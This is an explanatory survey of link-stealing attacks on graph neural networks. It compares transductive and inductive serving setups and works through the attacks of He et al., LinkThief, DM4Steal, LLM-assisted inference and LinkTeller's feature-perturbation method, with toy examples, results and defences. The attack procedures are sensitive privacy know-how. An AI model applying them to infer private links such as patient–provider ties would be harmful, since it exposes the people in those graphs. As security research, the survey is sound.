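# Transductive and inductive deployment of graph neural networks: what each exposes to attack

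## How graph neural networks are trained and served

A graph neural network (GNN) is a machine-learning model for graphs. A graph is a set of nodes, such as people, bank accounts or proteins, and the links between them, such as friendships, payments or physical interactions. Each node has features, a list of numbers that describe it. The model predicts something about a node, such as whether an account is fraudulent, from that node's features and those of the nodes around it. Businesses use GNNs for fraud detection and product recommendation, and other applications include drug discovery and healthcare analytics.

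An operator can deploy a trained GNN in two ways. Under transductive deployment, the model makes predictions only for nodes already in the graph during training. Under inductive deployment, it makes predictions for new nodes or whole new graphs. The choice matters for security because someone who can query the model may be able to infer links from its predictions, and links are often the data the owner least wants to reveal. *GNNBleed* (Song, Kabir and Mehnaz, 2023) describes a healthcare network in which a link between a patient and a provider can reveal the patient's condition. *Stealing Links from Graph Neural Networks* (He, Jia and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of chemical networks, where establishing a single link may take an expensive experiment. How easily an attacker can infer links depends partly on how the operator trained the model, and at least as much on who holds the graph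 when the model makes a prediction.

### Message passing

The standard example of a GNN is the graph convolutional network (GCN), which Kipf and Welling (2016), in *Semi-Supervised Classification with Graph Convolutional Networks*, introduced. Each of its layers applies one formula:

$$H^{(l+1)} = \sigma\left(\tilde{D}^{-1/2}\,\tilde{A}\,\tilde{D}^{-1/2}\,H^{(l)}\,W^{(l)}\right)$$

Here $H^{(l)}$ is a table with one row per node, holding that node's current values, which start as its raw features. $\tilde{A}$ is the adjacency matrix, which has a 1 wherever a link joins two nodes and a 0 elsewhere, with a 1 added to each diagonal entry so that each node counts as its own neighbour. $\tilde{D}$ holds the number of neighbours each node has, itself included. Multiplying by these matrices replaces each node's row with a weighted sum of its own row and its neighbours' rows. In the sum for node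 $v$, the row of node $u$ has weight $1/\sqrt{\tilde{d}_u \tilde{d}_v}$, where $\tilde{d}_u$ and $\tilde{d}_v$ are the two nodes' neighbour counts. $W^{(l)}$ is a matrix of weights that training adjusts, and $\sigma$ is a nonlinear function, such as one that turns negative numbers into zero. After the last layer, a softmax function converts each node's row into a posterior, the list of class probabilities that the model returns for that node.

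In each layer, every node combines its neighbours' values with its own, a step called message passing. After one layer, a node's row contains information from its direct neighbours. In the second layer, those neighbours' rows already contain information from their own neighbours, so information has travelled two links. After $k$ layers, a node's output depends on the features of every node within $k$ links, its k-hop neighbourhood, and no others. (In a GCN, the output also depends on link counts one step farther out, because the weight on a node $k$ links away depends on how many neighbours that node has.) In practice, $k$ rarely exceeds two. Wu, He and colleagues (2024), in *Link Stealing Attacks Against Inductive Graph Neural Networks*, explain that the neighbourhoods of different nodes overlap more as layers are added, which can make the nodes' values too similar to be useful.

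*Deeper Insights into Graph Convolutional Networks for Semi-Supervised Learning* (Li, Han and Wu, 2018) compared GCNs with ordinary neural networks that ignored the links between nodes. With two layers each, the ordinary network reached 56% accuracy and the GCN reached 80%. Much of that gain presumably comes from homophily, the tendency of linked nodes to share labels or features, although Kipf and Welling stress that a link need not mean similarity.

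A toy graph makes the arithmetic concrete. Take four nodes, a, b, c and d, with one feature each: 1, 0, 0.5 and 0. The only link joins a and b. For the model, take a single layer that replaces each node's value with the average over the node and its neighbours. (This is the mean layer that Hamilton, Ying and Leskovec (2017), in *Inductive Representation Learning on Large Graphs*, derived from the GCN, with the weight set to 1 and no nonlinear function.)

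| Node | Feature | Neighbours | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| a | 1 | b | (1 + 0) / 2 = 0.5 |
| b | 0 | a | (0 + 1) / 2 = 0.5 |
| c | 0.5 | none | 0.5 |
| d | 0 | none | 0 |

The GCN's own weighting gives the same numbers here, because a and b each have a neighbour count of two and $1/\sqrt{2 \cdot 2}$ is one half. Nodes b and d have the same feature, and their outputs differ only because of b's link. Node c has the same output as a and b but no link to either, so equal outputs are weak evidence of a link.

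### Transductive and inductive learning

Kipf and Welling built the GCN for what they call transductive node classification. One of their datasets, Cora, is a network of 2,708 documents in seven classes, joined by 5,429 citation links. They trained on the labels of 20 documents per class, 140 in all, but used the features and links of all 2,708. The test documents therefore help to set the weights even though their labels stay hidden, because their features pass along the links into the values computed for labelled documents.

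Hamilton and colleagues designed GraphSAGE for graphs that keep growing, such as Reddit's posts or YouTube's users and videos. Most earlier methods learned a separate vector for each node, so a new node required more training. GraphSAGE instead learns functions that combine the features in a node's neighbourhood, and an operator can apply those functions to nodes added after training. To bound the computation for each prediction, GraphSAGE randomly samples neighbours at each hop instead of using them all (25 and 10 in their experiments). They tested the method on academic papers and Reddit posts that were absent from training, and on protein-interaction graphs that were entirely new to the model.

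Transductive and inductive are settings in which a model is used, not properties of its architecture. A GCN can be used in either, because the size of its weight matrices depends on the number of features and classes, not the number of nodes. The same weights will therefore run on any graph whose nodes have the same kinds of features. GraphSAGE's mean layer is roughly a GCN in inductive use.

Gosch, Geisler and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Training for Graph Neural Networks*, state the contrast formally. Let the training graph $\mathcal{G}$ have $n$ nodes, of which the first $m$ have labels. The transductive task is to minimise the number of errors on the remaining nodes of that same graph:

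$$\sum_{i=m+1}^{n} \ell_{0/1}\left(f_\theta(\mathcal{G})_i,\, y_i\right)$$

where $f_\theta(\mathcal{G})_i$ is the model's prediction for node $i$, $y_i$ is the true label, and $\ell_{0/1}$ is 1 for an error and 0 otherwise. In the inductive task a new graph $\mathcal{G}'$ arrives after training, and the aim is to minimise the expected number of errors on its new nodes $\mathcal{I}$, over all the graphs that might arrive:

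$$\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{i \in \mathcal{I}} \ell_{0/1}\left(f_\theta(\mathcal{G}')_i,\, y'_i\right)\right]$$

The new graph may be the old one with nodes added, the old one with existing nodes and links changed (the sum then runs over the old nodes too), or an unrelated graph. So if an attacker alters a graph after training, the problem is, strictly speaking, inductive, even if the attacker adds no nodes.

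### Four facts that the two words bundle together

These definitions describe a learning problem and leave open most of what matters about the service built around the model. Attack papers also use the same term for services that work quite differently. At least four questions about the service need separate answers.

The definitions of "transductive" and "inductive" come closest to settling whether the queried nodes were in training. Among other things, this determines whether it makes sense to ask if the operator trained on a particular node. *Bayesian Membership Privacy for Graph Neural Networks* (2026) calls that question ill-defined in the transductive regime, where every node is part of the training input, and meaningful only in the inductive one. But even on this point, the terms are used inconsistently. Wu and colleagues' 2024 attack targets an inductive model, but the nodes the attacker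 queries come from the training graph.

A service may store a graph and read it whenever it answers a query. Alternatively, the user may build a graph and send it with the query. With such a caller-supplied graph, the service reads no private graph to answer. In the toy example, a service with the stored graph returns 0.5 for node b because it averages b with a. If the caller sends b alone, the same model returns 0, as it does for d. The link between a and b can affect that second answer only if it influenced the weights during training.

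Papers use "inductive" both when the model's host holds the links and when the caller supplies the subgraph. *LINKTELLER* (Wu, Long and colleagues, 2021) describes a setting in which Alice has the links and Bob has the features. Bob sends features for nodes that were absent from training, and Alice runs the model on them together with her private links. In the 2024 attack, by a different group, the caller builds the subgraph from whatever the caller knows.

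Attacks differ in what a query contains. He et al. work in the transductive setting and send only a node's identifier, since the service already has everything else. In LinkTeller, the query is a set of nodes with their features. In the 2024 attack, it is a subgraph, which can be as small as a single node with a link to itself. Recent work on membership inference has begun to treat the query's contents as a separate variable. *Impact of Graph Structure on Membership-Inference Risk for Graph Neural Networks* (2026) has each query supply a subgraph and distinguishes the links available at inference from those available in training.

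Studies differ on whether the graph can change and who can change it. Song and colleagues model a live service as a series of snapshots, $G_1, G_2, \ldots, G_T$, and predictions always come from the latest one. The provider decides whether updates happen weekly, hourly or in real time. Users, including an attacker, can change the graph by using the service, for instance by opening an account or making a payment. In the attack by He and colleagues, nobody modifies the graph. In LinkTeller, only the attacker does, by sending altered features. Song and colleagues let everyone modify it, so other people's activity interferes with the attacker's measurements.

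The 2024 paper presents a graph supplied by the caller as the more common scenario, and considers LinkTeller's assumption of an all-knowing graph holder a strong one. Song and colleagues take the opposite view, describing providers that maintain a private graph and give each user access to a small part of it. They name Amazon, LinkedIn and the startup Kumo.ai as users of inductive GNNs on changing graphs. Product documentation suggests that both arrangements exist in practice.

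### A service that offers both modes

Amazon Neptune is a graph database from AWS, Amazon's cloud business. Its machine-learning feature, Neptune ML, offers both transductive and inductive inference. According to AWS's *Making predictions based on evolving graph data*, a transductive query looks up a prediction computed at training time. For an inductive query, Neptune builds the relevant subgraph from the database, fetches its properties and runs the GNN at query time. This takes longer, but the prediction reflects the current graph and can involve nodes and links that did not exist at training time. AWS introduced the inductive mode in December 2022 and also promoted it as a way to save money, because a customer can train on a representative sample of a graph and then get predictions for any entity in it (AWS, 2022).

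In the example queries in AWS's *Neptune ML predicates used in Gremlin inference queries*, the caller sends only a node's identifier, the property to predict and a few options (Gremlin is the database's query language). Inference is transductive by default, and one extra option makes it inductive. Both modes take the features and links from the graph stored in the database, but transductive inference returns a stored prediction and inductive inference computes a new one. An attacker's actions therefore can't affect a transductive prediction until the operator refreshes it.

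The same documentation settles some smaller points that attack papers tend to assume:

- The model's number of layers determines how many hops Neptune follows from the target node, and a second parameter sets how many neighbours it samples at each hop.
- The sampling is random by default, so an identical inductive query can return different predictions. This would add noise to an attacker's observations, but a caller can request deterministic sampling, which removes most of it.
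- A reply holds one result per node unless the caller raises the limit, which can go up to 100, and the caller can ask for confidence scores. Together these options should expose something close to the full posterior.

Neptune's "transductive" label does not even guarantee that a node was in training. AWS's *Incremental transductive workflows* describes how an operator can update the stored predictions after new nodes or links arrive, without retraining the model. A node added this way receives a "transductive" prediction from a model that never trained on it.

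Neptune also helps test the reasoning in *Practical Bayes-Optimal Membership Inference Attacks* (2025), which sets the transductive setting aside because the data holder keeps control of the model and uses it mainly to label its own nodes. That may be reasonable for membership inference, but it does not hold for link inference, because predictions can leave the organisation even when the model stays inside it. He et al. give the example of a social network that uses another company's tool to train a GNN for detecting fake accounts, then sends that company some of the predictions for debugging. However, someone who can run arbitrary queries against a graph database can generally read the links directly, so link inference against a system like Neptune is a threat mainly where an application sits between the user and the database and passes on only the predictions.

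Some serving interfaces require the caller to supply the graph. GraphStorm is an open-source toolkit from AWS for training GNNs on large graphs. Its *Real-time Inference on Amazon SageMaker* specifies a request that contains the nodes, their features, the links between them and a list of target nodes. The reply gives a number for every class. The documentation calls these numbers logits, meaning raw scores, but in its example they add up to 1, as posterior probabilities do. NVIDIA's *Passing Data to Triton Inference Server* describes a similar interface for a model of users, merchants and the transactions between them, where the caller also supplies the features and connectivity.

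For security purposes, such an endpoint counts as having a caller-supplied graph only if a potential attacker can call it directly. GraphStorm recommends extracting the subgraph from a graph database such as Neptune, and AWS's *Amazon Neptune Database now integrates with GraphStorm for scalable graph machine learning* (2025) advertises that combination for fraud detection on live data. In such a system, the model endpoint receives a complete subgraph from another part of the operator's software. From the position of a customer who makes a payment and learns only that the bank has declined it, the graph is stored. If the operator exposed the endpoint directly to outsiders, they would have to supply the graph themselves.

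| Service or attack | Queried nodes in training? | Holder of the graph at query time | Content of a query | Can the graph change? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neptune ML, transductive | Usually | Service | Identifier | Yes, but answers change only on refresh |
| Neptune ML, inductive | Not necessarily | Service | Identifier | Yes |
| GraphStorm endpoint | Not necessarily | Caller of the endpoint | Subgraph with features | Caller chooses it each time |
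| He and colleagues | Yes | Service | Identifier | No |
| LinkTeller, inductive case | No | Service | Features of a set of nodes | Links can; caller alters features |
| Song and colleagues | Not necessarily | Service | Request about the attacker's own nodes | Yes, by all users |
| Wu and colleagues (2024) | Yes | Caller | Subgraph with features | Caller chooses it each time |

### What attackers want and how researchers score them

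An attacker usually has black-box access, meaning they can send queries and see the outputs but not the weights. With this access, the attacker may attempt link inference, which many papers call link stealing, by using the outputs to work out whether two nodes are linked. The links may be in the training graph or in the stored graph that the service reads at query time, and these two sets of links differ in a growing graph. In membership inference, the attacker tries to work out whether the operator used a given node in training. In model extraction, the attacker trains a copy of the model from the answers to queries. In an evasion attack, the attacker changes the graph or its features after training to cause errors.

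Researchers score link inference with four measures. Precision is the share of the attacker's guessed links that are real, and recall is the share of real links that the attacker finds. F1 combines the two as $2PR/(P+R)$, where $P$ is precision and $R$ is recall, so it is high only when both are. These three measures require the attacker to choose a cut-off between "linked" and "not linked". AUC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, needs no cut-off, so He and colleagues chose it as their main measure. It equals the probability that the attacker's method ranks a randomly chosen linked pair above a randomly chosen unlinked pair, with ties counting half. Random guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect ranking scores 1.

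The same attack can look mediocre or fairly good depending on the measure. Suppose an attacker obtains the outputs of the toy graph, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5 and 0, and guesses that any two nodes with equal outputs share a link. Of the six possible pairs, the attacker picks a–b, a–c and b–c, but only a–b is a real link. Precision is 1/3, recall is 1 and F1 is 0.5. If the attacker instead ranks pairs by how close their outputs are, the real link ties with two of the five unlinked pairs and ranks above the other three, so the AUC is (0.5 + 0.5 + 3)/5 = 0.8.

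In a realistic graph the gap is much wider, because almost all pairs are unlinked. Cora's 2,708 nodes make about 3.67 million pairs, of which roughly 5,400 are links. An attack that finds every link and wrongly flags just 1% of the other pairs has an AUC of at least 0.99, but it also produces about 36,600 false alarms, so only about 13% of the pairs it flags are linked. Papers often avoid this problem by testing on a smaller sample of linked and unlinked pairs, but then the result depends on which unlinked pairs the researchers choose. Song and colleagues object that random sampling inflates the scores, because most random pairs are far apart in the graph, where even a crude attack can tell that no link exists. Unlinked nodes that are close together are harder to classify. *VertexSerum* (2023) proposed a related, stricter test, the intra-class AUC, which counts only pairs of nodes from the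 same class, so an attack cannot do well merely by noticing that two nodes have the same label.

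## Inferring links when the caller sends only node identifiers

He et al. presented the first link inference attack on GNNs at USENIX Security in 2021. The attack targets a transductive service that returns a node's posterior when the caller sends the node's identifier.

An identifier is enough because the service computes a node's posterior from the node's full k-hop neighbourhood. If nodes $u$ and $v$ are linked, each node's features contribute to the other's posterior, even if the attacker doesn't know about the link. The two nodes also share much of their wider neighbourhood. In a two-layer model, for example, $u$'s posterior depends on every neighbour of $v$. This overlap tends to make the posteriors of linked nodes similar, so the attacker can test for a link by querying two nodes and comparing their posteriors.

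### Three kinds of background knowledge

An attacker may know more than the posteriors. He and colleagues consider three kinds of extra knowledge:

- the features of the target's nodes, along with a few of their labels
- a partial graph, meaning some of the real links
- a shadow dataset, which is a different graph with its own features and links, on which the attacker can train a practice GNN

The attacker either has or lacks each of three kinds of background knowledge (the nodes' features, some of the graph's links, and another dataset with its own graph), which gives eight attacks. Xinlei He and colleagues tested them on three citation networks (Citeseer, Cora and Pubmed) and five chemical datasets (AIDS, COX2, DHFR, ENZYMES and PROTEINS_full). The main target was a two-layer graph convolutional network trained on the labels of 10% of the nodes. For each dataset, they took all the linked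 pairs of nodes and an equal number of random unlinked pairs, then trained attack models on half of these pairs and tested them on the other half.

The table gives their AUC scores for Citeseer, where every attack did well, and AIDS, where the results varied much more. Rows with a shadow dataset use the one that worked best.

| Features | Partial graph | Shadow dataset | AUC, Citeseer | AUC, AIDS |
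|---|---|---|---|---|
| No | No | No | 0.959 | 0.691 |
| No | No | Yes | 0.965 | 0.730 |
| Yes | No | No | 0.878 | No figure given |
| No | Yes | No | 0.973 | 0.961 |
| No | Yes | Yes | 0.967 | 0.763 |
| Yes | No | Yes | 0.969 | 0.875 |
| Yes | Yes | No | 0.981 | 0.979 |
| Yes | Yes | Yes | 0.977 | 0.925 |

The partial graph helps most, followed by the features, and the shadow dataset helps least. On Citeseer, none of them can help much, because an attacker with no background knowledge already scores 0.959.

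Two results look odd, since extra knowledge should never hurt an attacker who can ignore it. Features alone score 0.878, which is lower than the score with no knowledge at all, presumably because that attack compares the nodes' features directly and leaves out the posteriors. Adding a shadow dataset to a partial graph also lowers the score, sharply on AIDS. Different datasets have different numbers of classes, so their posteriors have different lengths. An attack model trained on both datasets therefore can't compare posteriors entry by entry and has to rely on cruder summaries. An attacker with a partial graph would do better to discard the shadow dataset.

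### The attack with no background knowledge

With only posteriors to work with, the attacker computes a distance between the two and guesses that a small distance means a link. He and colleagues tried eight distance measures. The best was correlation distance:

$$d(u,v) = 1 - \frac{(p_u - \bar{p}_u)\cdot(p_v - \bar{p}_v)}{\lVert p_u - \bar{p}_u\rVert\,\lVert p_v - \bar{p}_v\rVert}$$

Here $p_u$ is the posterior of node $u$ and $\bar{p}_u$ is the average of its entries. The distance is 0 when the two posteriors rise and fall across the classes in the same proportions, and it grows towards 2 as they move in opposite directions. On Citeseer, correlation distance scored 0.959 and the worst measure scored 0.801. Correlation distance would be a poor choice for a model with only two classes, such as "fraud" and "not fraud", because it would ignore the model's confidence. It would equal 0 whenever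 the model gave both nodes the same more likely class and 2 otherwise.

The attacker needs a cut-off distance to decide which pairs are linked. To set it, He and colleagues used k-means clustering, which here splits the distances into two groups, and treated pairs in the group with smaller distances as linked. On Citeseer this gave a precision of 0.788 and a recall of 0.991. They call the method effective, but on the five chemical datasets precision was only 0.50 to 0.56, compared with the 0.5 that labelling every pair as linked would have given.

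Even the Citeseer result would not carry over to a search of the whole graph, where almost all pairs are unlinked. The two scores imply that the attack flags about 27% of unlinked pairs, so only about one flagged pair in 300 would be a real link. A stricter cut-off would help, but distance is less informative among pairs that are already close. On Pubmed, the AUC was 0.874 overall and 0.608 among pairs less than 0.01 apart. The attack is therefore more useful for checking a suspected link than for reconstructing the graph.

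In the four-node example from the previous section, the distance test finds the link between a and b, but it also raises false alarms by pairing each of them with c, because all three have the same output.

An attacker who knows the nodes' features can resolve this. In the attack by He and colleagues, the attacker trains a reference model, an ordinary neural network that uses the features but not the links. For each pair of nodes, the attacker then takes the distance between the GNN's outputs and subtracts the distance between the reference model's outputs. A strongly negative result means that the GNN's outputs for the two nodes are much more alike than their features would explain. In the toy graph, the GNN's outputs for a, b, c and d are 0.5, 0.5, 0.5 and 0, and the distance between two outputs is their absolute difference. Suppose the reference model returns each node's feature, giving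 1, 0, 0.5 and 0. The real link, a–b, then has the lowest result, 0 − 1 = −1. The result is −0.5 for a–c, b–c and a–d, 0 for c–d, and 0.5 for b–d.

This worked less well on real data, where subtraction was not the best method on any of the eight datasets. On all five chemical datasets and one citation network, the attacker did best by comparing the raw features and ignoring the GNN. An attacker could therefore guess some of the links without the model, so a high AUC doesn't measure how much the model leaks. Comparing the attacks with conventional link prediction, which guesses missing links from the known part of the graph, gives better evidence of a leak. Most of the eight attacks beat conventional link prediction, and on COX2 all of them did.

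### Learning from known links or from another graph

An attacker who knows part of the graph can learn to recognize linked pairs from examples instead of assuming that linked nodes have similar posteriors. He and colleagues trained a small neural network on pairs that the attacker knew to be linked or unlinked. Its inputs were the eight distances, the entropies of the two posteriors (which measure how uncertain each prediction is) and entry-by-entry combinations of the posteriors, such as their products and differences. None of these inputs depends on the order of the two nodes, since the links have no direction.

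This attack scored between 0.882 and 0.973 across the eight datasets. The attacker knew half of the links, which is a generous assumption, but He and colleagues found that the size of the training set had little effect. Adding features raised the score above 0.95 on seven of the eight datasets. The attack with features also worked against other architectures. On Cora, it scored 0.964 against a GCN, 0.958 against a graph attention network (which learns how much weight to give each neighbour) and 0.883 against GraphSAGE.

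If the attacker knows none of the target's links, they can use a shadow dataset instead. The attacker trains a GNN on the shadow graph, queries it, and uses the results to train an attack model to tell linked from unlinked pairs in that graph. The attacker then applies the attack model to the target's posteriors. Because the number of classes may differ between the two datasets, the attack model's inputs are limited to the eight distances and four combinations of the entropies.

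The choice of shadow dataset affects how well the attack works. With Cora as the shadow for Citeseer, another citation network, the AUC was 0.965. With the chemical dataset AIDS it was 0.801, well below the 0.959 that the attacker could get with no shadow dataset. An attacker who can't check the results can't be sure whether the shadow dataset helped or hurt. Even the best shadow dataset usually added only a few hundredths to the AUC.

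### Where similarity misleads

The posteriors of linked nodes are similar for two reasons. Message passing mixes the nodes' features, and homophily means that the nodes were probably alike to begin with. Without homophily, mixing alone may not be enough. Zhang, Peng and colleagues (2024), in *LinkThief*, give the example of a model that predicts the gender of social network users. Men and women often follow each other, but the model gives them different posteriors, so an attack based on similarity misses those links. (Similarity is also a weak signal on graphs that were absent from training, for reasons the next section explains.)

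The effect can be severe. Zhang and colleagues tested He and colleagues' partial-graph attack on social networks from five regions of the streaming site Twitch, giving the attacker 30% of the links. The attack scored 0.53 to 0.59, barely better than guessing. It scored 0.57 to 0.62 on the Facebook networks of five US universities.

LinkThief adds information about the links surrounding each pair. It requires both a partial graph and a shadow graph, and has three stages:

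1. The attacker joins the two graphs by adding artificial links between them. A learning algorithm places these links so that nodes in the two graphs end up with similar representations.
2. For each pair of nodes, the attacker extracts the surrounding subgraph and labels every node in it by its distance from the two endpoints.
3. A GNN condenses the subgraph into a list of numbers. The attack model receives these together with the usual measures of similarity between posteriors.

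LinkThief scored 0.86 to 0.91 on Twitch and 0.85 to 0.89 on Facebook. It gained at most about 0.02 on citation networks, where similarity already worked, and did slightly worse than the partial-graph attack on Brazil's airport network. The main comparison does not include a link predictor that uses the same known links without querying the GNN. It is therefore unclear how much of the improvement on social networks comes from a leak from the model and how much from the links the attacker already had.

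The opposite error is to find links that don't exist. Take a chain of three nodes, p–q–r, with features 0, 1 and 0, and apply the same averaging layer as before. The outputs are 1/2, 1/3 and 1/2. The unlinked pair p–r is at distance 0 and each real link is at distance 1/6, so the distance test ranks the unlinked pair above both real links. Nodes that share a neighbour are prone to this error because the layer averages that neighbour's features into both of their outputs.

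*DM4Steal* (Chen, Ma and Zheng, 2024) addresses this problem with a diffusion model, a generative model that learns to remove noise from data. The attacker first runs an existing attack to get a rough guess at the graph. The attacker then adds varying amounts of noise to the real links available from a partial graph or a shadow dataset, and trains the diffusion model to remove it. Finally, the attacker runs the rough guess through the diffusion model, which repeatedly adjusts it towards the kind of graph it was trained on.

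DM4Steal's results are mixed, although Chen and colleagues claim it is the best attack for all six combinations of knowledge they tested. With only a partial graph, it reached at most 0.925 on Cora, against 0.954 for He and colleagues' attack, and it also did worse on DHFR. Its performance depends heavily on the first guess. When the attacker had all three kinds of knowledge and started from He and colleagues' attack, the diffusion step raised the AUC on three datasets and lowered it on five.

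### Language models as attackers

Nodes often come with text, which the attacks above use only as numerical features, if at all. In *Large Language Models for Link Stealing Attacks Against Graph Neural Networks*, Guan, Zhu and colleagues (2024) gave a language model the titles and abstracts of two papers, along with their posteriors, and asked whether the papers were linked. They fine-tuned Vicuna-7B, a small open model, on known links (2,000 for Cora and Citeseer, 5,000 for Pubmed and 30,000 for the much larger Ogbn-arxiv).

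| Dataset | Accuracy, language model | Accuracy, best earlier method tested |
|---|---|---|
| Cora | 90.3% | 87.8% |
| Citeseer | 93.3% | 90.9% |
| Pubmed | 94.1% | 86.7% |
| Ogbn-arxiv | 97.5% | 91.2% |

This approach also handles posteriors of different lengths, since a language model can read a list of any length. One attack model can therefore learn from several datasets and attack them all. When the attacker knows no links, Guan and colleagues fine-tune the model to judge whether two papers belong to the same category, then ask it about links. Training on categories instead of links relies on homophily even more explicitly than the distance test does.

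As with LinkThief, some of the gain may have little to do with the GNN. Two abstracts on the same narrow topic already suggest that one paper cites the other, and the main comparison doesn't include a language model given the text without the posteriors. Language models have also improved greatly since 2024, so a current one could probably infer more from the same text.

### Changing the posteriors as a defence

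The simplest defence is to return less of the model's output. He et al. tried returning only the two largest probabilities for each node. This lowered the partial-graph attack's AUC from 0.961 to 0.855 on AIDS but only from 0.973 to 0.958 on Citeseer.

More elaborate defences exploit the fact that a node's posterior can change substantially without changing its predicted class. Mostafiz, Karim and Bertino (2025), in *How Feasible is Augmenting Fake Nodes with Learnable Features as a Counter-strategy*, give the example of two linked nodes with posteriors [0.3, 0.7] and [0.4, 0.6]. Changing these to [0.13, 0.87] and [0.45, 0.55] keeps both nodes in the second class but increases the distance between the posteriors from 0.14 to 0.45.

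To produce such shifts, the operator adds fake nodes to the training graph. An algorithm divides the graph into clusters, and the operator attaches one fake node to the centre of each, where it can influence many real nodes within a hop or two. Cora received 10 fake nodes, Citeseer 20 and Pubmed 60. The operator then trains the GNN and trains a stand-in attacker on its posteriors. Finally, the operator adjusts the fake nodes' features to make the posteriors of linked nodes less similar, so that the stand-in attacker fails while the real nodes' predictions stay correct.

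Protection usually cost accuracy, though the amount varied widely:

| Model and dataset | Change in accuracy | AUC of the no-knowledge attack |
|---|---|---|
| GraphSAGE, Cora | 78.7% to 81% | 0.92 to 0.86 |
| GraphSAGE, Citeseer | 68.7% to 58.4% | 0.93 to 0.75 |
| GCN, Pubmed (tuned for privacy) | Down 24 percentage points | 0.87 to 0.57 |

On Cora, the defence did not reduce accuracy but gave little protection. On Pubmed, it nearly defeated the attack, but the model lost about 30% of its correct predictions. For GCNs, defences that add noise to the links under edge differential privacy always protected the links better, but often reduced accuracy more.

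The no-knowledge attack is also the easiest to stop. Mostafiz and colleagues train their stand-in attacker only once because they reason that one that kept adapting would always overcome the defence. Real attackers may well adapt. An attacker with a partial graph can train on the altered posteriors, and on Citeseer with GraphSAGE that attack still scored 0.83, down from 0.94. It scored 0.86 when the attacker also had features.

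*GRID* (2025) aims to avoid the loss of accuracy by leaving the model's predictions unchanged. But any defence that only makes linked nodes look less alike is still vulnerable to an attacker who measures something other than similarity. Mostafiz and colleagues also tested their fake nodes against LinkTeller, which changes one node's features and checks whether another node's posterior changes. On Citeseer with GraphSAGE, the fake nodes reduced LinkTeller's AUC only from 0.99 to 0.97.

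## Inferring links when the caller sends features and the server holds the edges

In the attacks by He and colleagues, the caller names a node and can only observe the posterior returned. A caller who also supplies the nodes' features can change one node's features, query again and check which other nodes' posteriors change. Wu and colleagues based LinkTeller on this idea and presented it at the IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy in 2022.

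The setting was motivated by a real case in which an international internet company wanted to build one model from the data of two divisions. One division, "Alice", records which users interact with each other, and the other, "Bob", records how users behave. Privacy concerns prevent Alice from sharing the interaction data with Bob, so Alice trains a GNN on its own links and Bob's features and labels, then lets Bob query the model with the features of new users. Bob never sees the links, but the posteriors it receives depend on them.

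Bob needs less knowledge than most of the attackers in He et al., but more access. He doesn't know any links or the model's architecture, and he has no shadow dataset. However, he must have features for every node he wants to investigate, be free to alter them, and be able to submit the same nodes repeatedly.

### The attack

LinkTeller has five steps:

1. Bob sends the features of $n$ nodes and records the posteriors.
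2. He multiplies the features of one node, $v$, by $1+\Delta$, where $\Delta$ is a small number. He leaves the other nodes as they were and queries again.
3. For every other node $u$, he measures how far the posterior moved and divides by $\Delta$. The result is the influence of $v$ on $u$:

$$I(v \to u) = \frac{\lVert p'_u - p_u \rVert}{\Delta}$$

4. He repeats this for each of the $n$ nodes.
5. He ranks the pairs by influence and labels the top $\hat{k}\,n(n-1)/2$ of them as linked. Here $\hat{k}$ is his guess at the graph's density, the share of all pairs that are linked.

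In the four-node example, a has feature 1 and b has feature 0. Raising a's feature to 1.1 changes b's output from 0.5 to 0.55 and leaves c at 0.5 and d at 0. The influence of a on b is therefore 0.05/0.1 = 0.5, and the influence between every other pair is 0. Given the correct density of one edge among six pairs, Bob picks only a–b, whereas the distance test could not separate a–b from a–c and b–c. LinkTeller also recovers the chain p–q–r correctly, because scaling q's feature changes the outputs of both p and r, while p and r cannot affect each other through a single layer.

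In the example, b's feature is 0, so multiplying it by 1.1 changes nothing, and b appears to have no influence on a. Bob finds the link only by changing a's feature and checking b's output. He would miss a link between two nodes whose features were all zero, although he could probably avoid this by adding a small amount to the features instead of scaling them.

Bob needs few queries because each one returns posteriors for the whole set, so he can measure one node's influence on all the others with a single altered query. Wu and colleagues count $2n$ queries for $n$ nodes because their algorithm requests the unaltered posteriors again for every node. If the service is deterministic and the graph stays the same, Bob needs only one unaltered query, which reduces the total to $n+1$. Each of their tests used 500 nodes, so he could check all 124,750 pairs with 501 queries. Their $2n$-query version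 took 11 to 31 seconds on randomly sampled nodes.

### Why distant nodes have no influence

Wu and colleagues prove that in a $k$-layer GCN, two nodes more than $k$ links apart have zero influence on each other. An attacker who measures nonzero influence between two nodes therefore knows that they are within $k$ links of each other.

The one-layer case is short. Leaving out the normalisation and the nonlinear function, the model's output is $AXW$, where $A$ is the adjacency matrix, $X$ holds the features and $W$ the weights. Scaling node $v$ changes only its own row of $X$, by $\Delta x_v$. The output for node $u$ then changes by

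$$\Delta\, A_{uv}\, x_v W$$

If $u$ and $v$ have no link, $A_{uv}$ is 0 and so is the change.

The proof for more layers rests on which rows differ between the original and altered runs. At the start, only $v$'s row differs. The weights multiply each row separately and the nonlinear function acts on each entry separately, so neither spreads the difference to other nodes. Only multiplication by the adjacency matrix mixes rows, and it carries the difference one link farther per layer. After $k$ layers, nodes more than $k$ links from $v$ still have exactly the same output in both runs. Normalisation does not affect the argument, because it depends on link counts and Bob changes only features.

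The theorem lets Bob rule out links, but he can use it to confirm one only in a one-layer model, where any influence between two nodes means that they are linked. Most GCNs have two layers, so nodes that merely share a neighbour also influence each other, and Bob has to assume that direct links produce larger effects. Wu and colleagues say this assumption generally holds in practice because training tends to produce weights that favour direct neighbours, but they acknowledge that it isn't guaranteed.

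Applying the averaging layer twice to p–q–r shows how the assumption can fail. If all three nodes have feature 1, the influence between linked nodes is 0.28 or 0.42, depending on the direction, and between p and r it is only 0.17. If p has feature 3 instead, its influence on r rises to 0.5. The unlinked pair p–r then ranks above the linked pair q–r, whose influence is still 0.42 in the stronger direction. Song and colleagues point out that each node on a path transforms the message passing through it, so the effect at the far end also contains information about the path. LinkTeller uses only the size of that effect.

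### Results on graphs absent from training

For the main experiments, Wu and colleagues trained a two-layer GCN on Twitch's Spanish friendship network to predict whether a streamer uses explicit language, then ran it on five networks from other countries. They also attacked unseen parts of PPI (a collection of protein-interaction graphs) and Flickr (a network of images). For each test they sampled 500 nodes, gave the attacker the true density (rounded to one significant figure) and averaged the results over three draws.

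The table shows results for nodes drawn at random. The last column gives results for He and colleagues' no-knowledge attack, which compares posteriors by correlation distance.

| Graph | Share of pairs linked | LinkTeller, precision | LinkTeller, recall | Posterior similarity, precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Twitch-RU | 0.43% | 71.8% | 78.5% | 0.0% |
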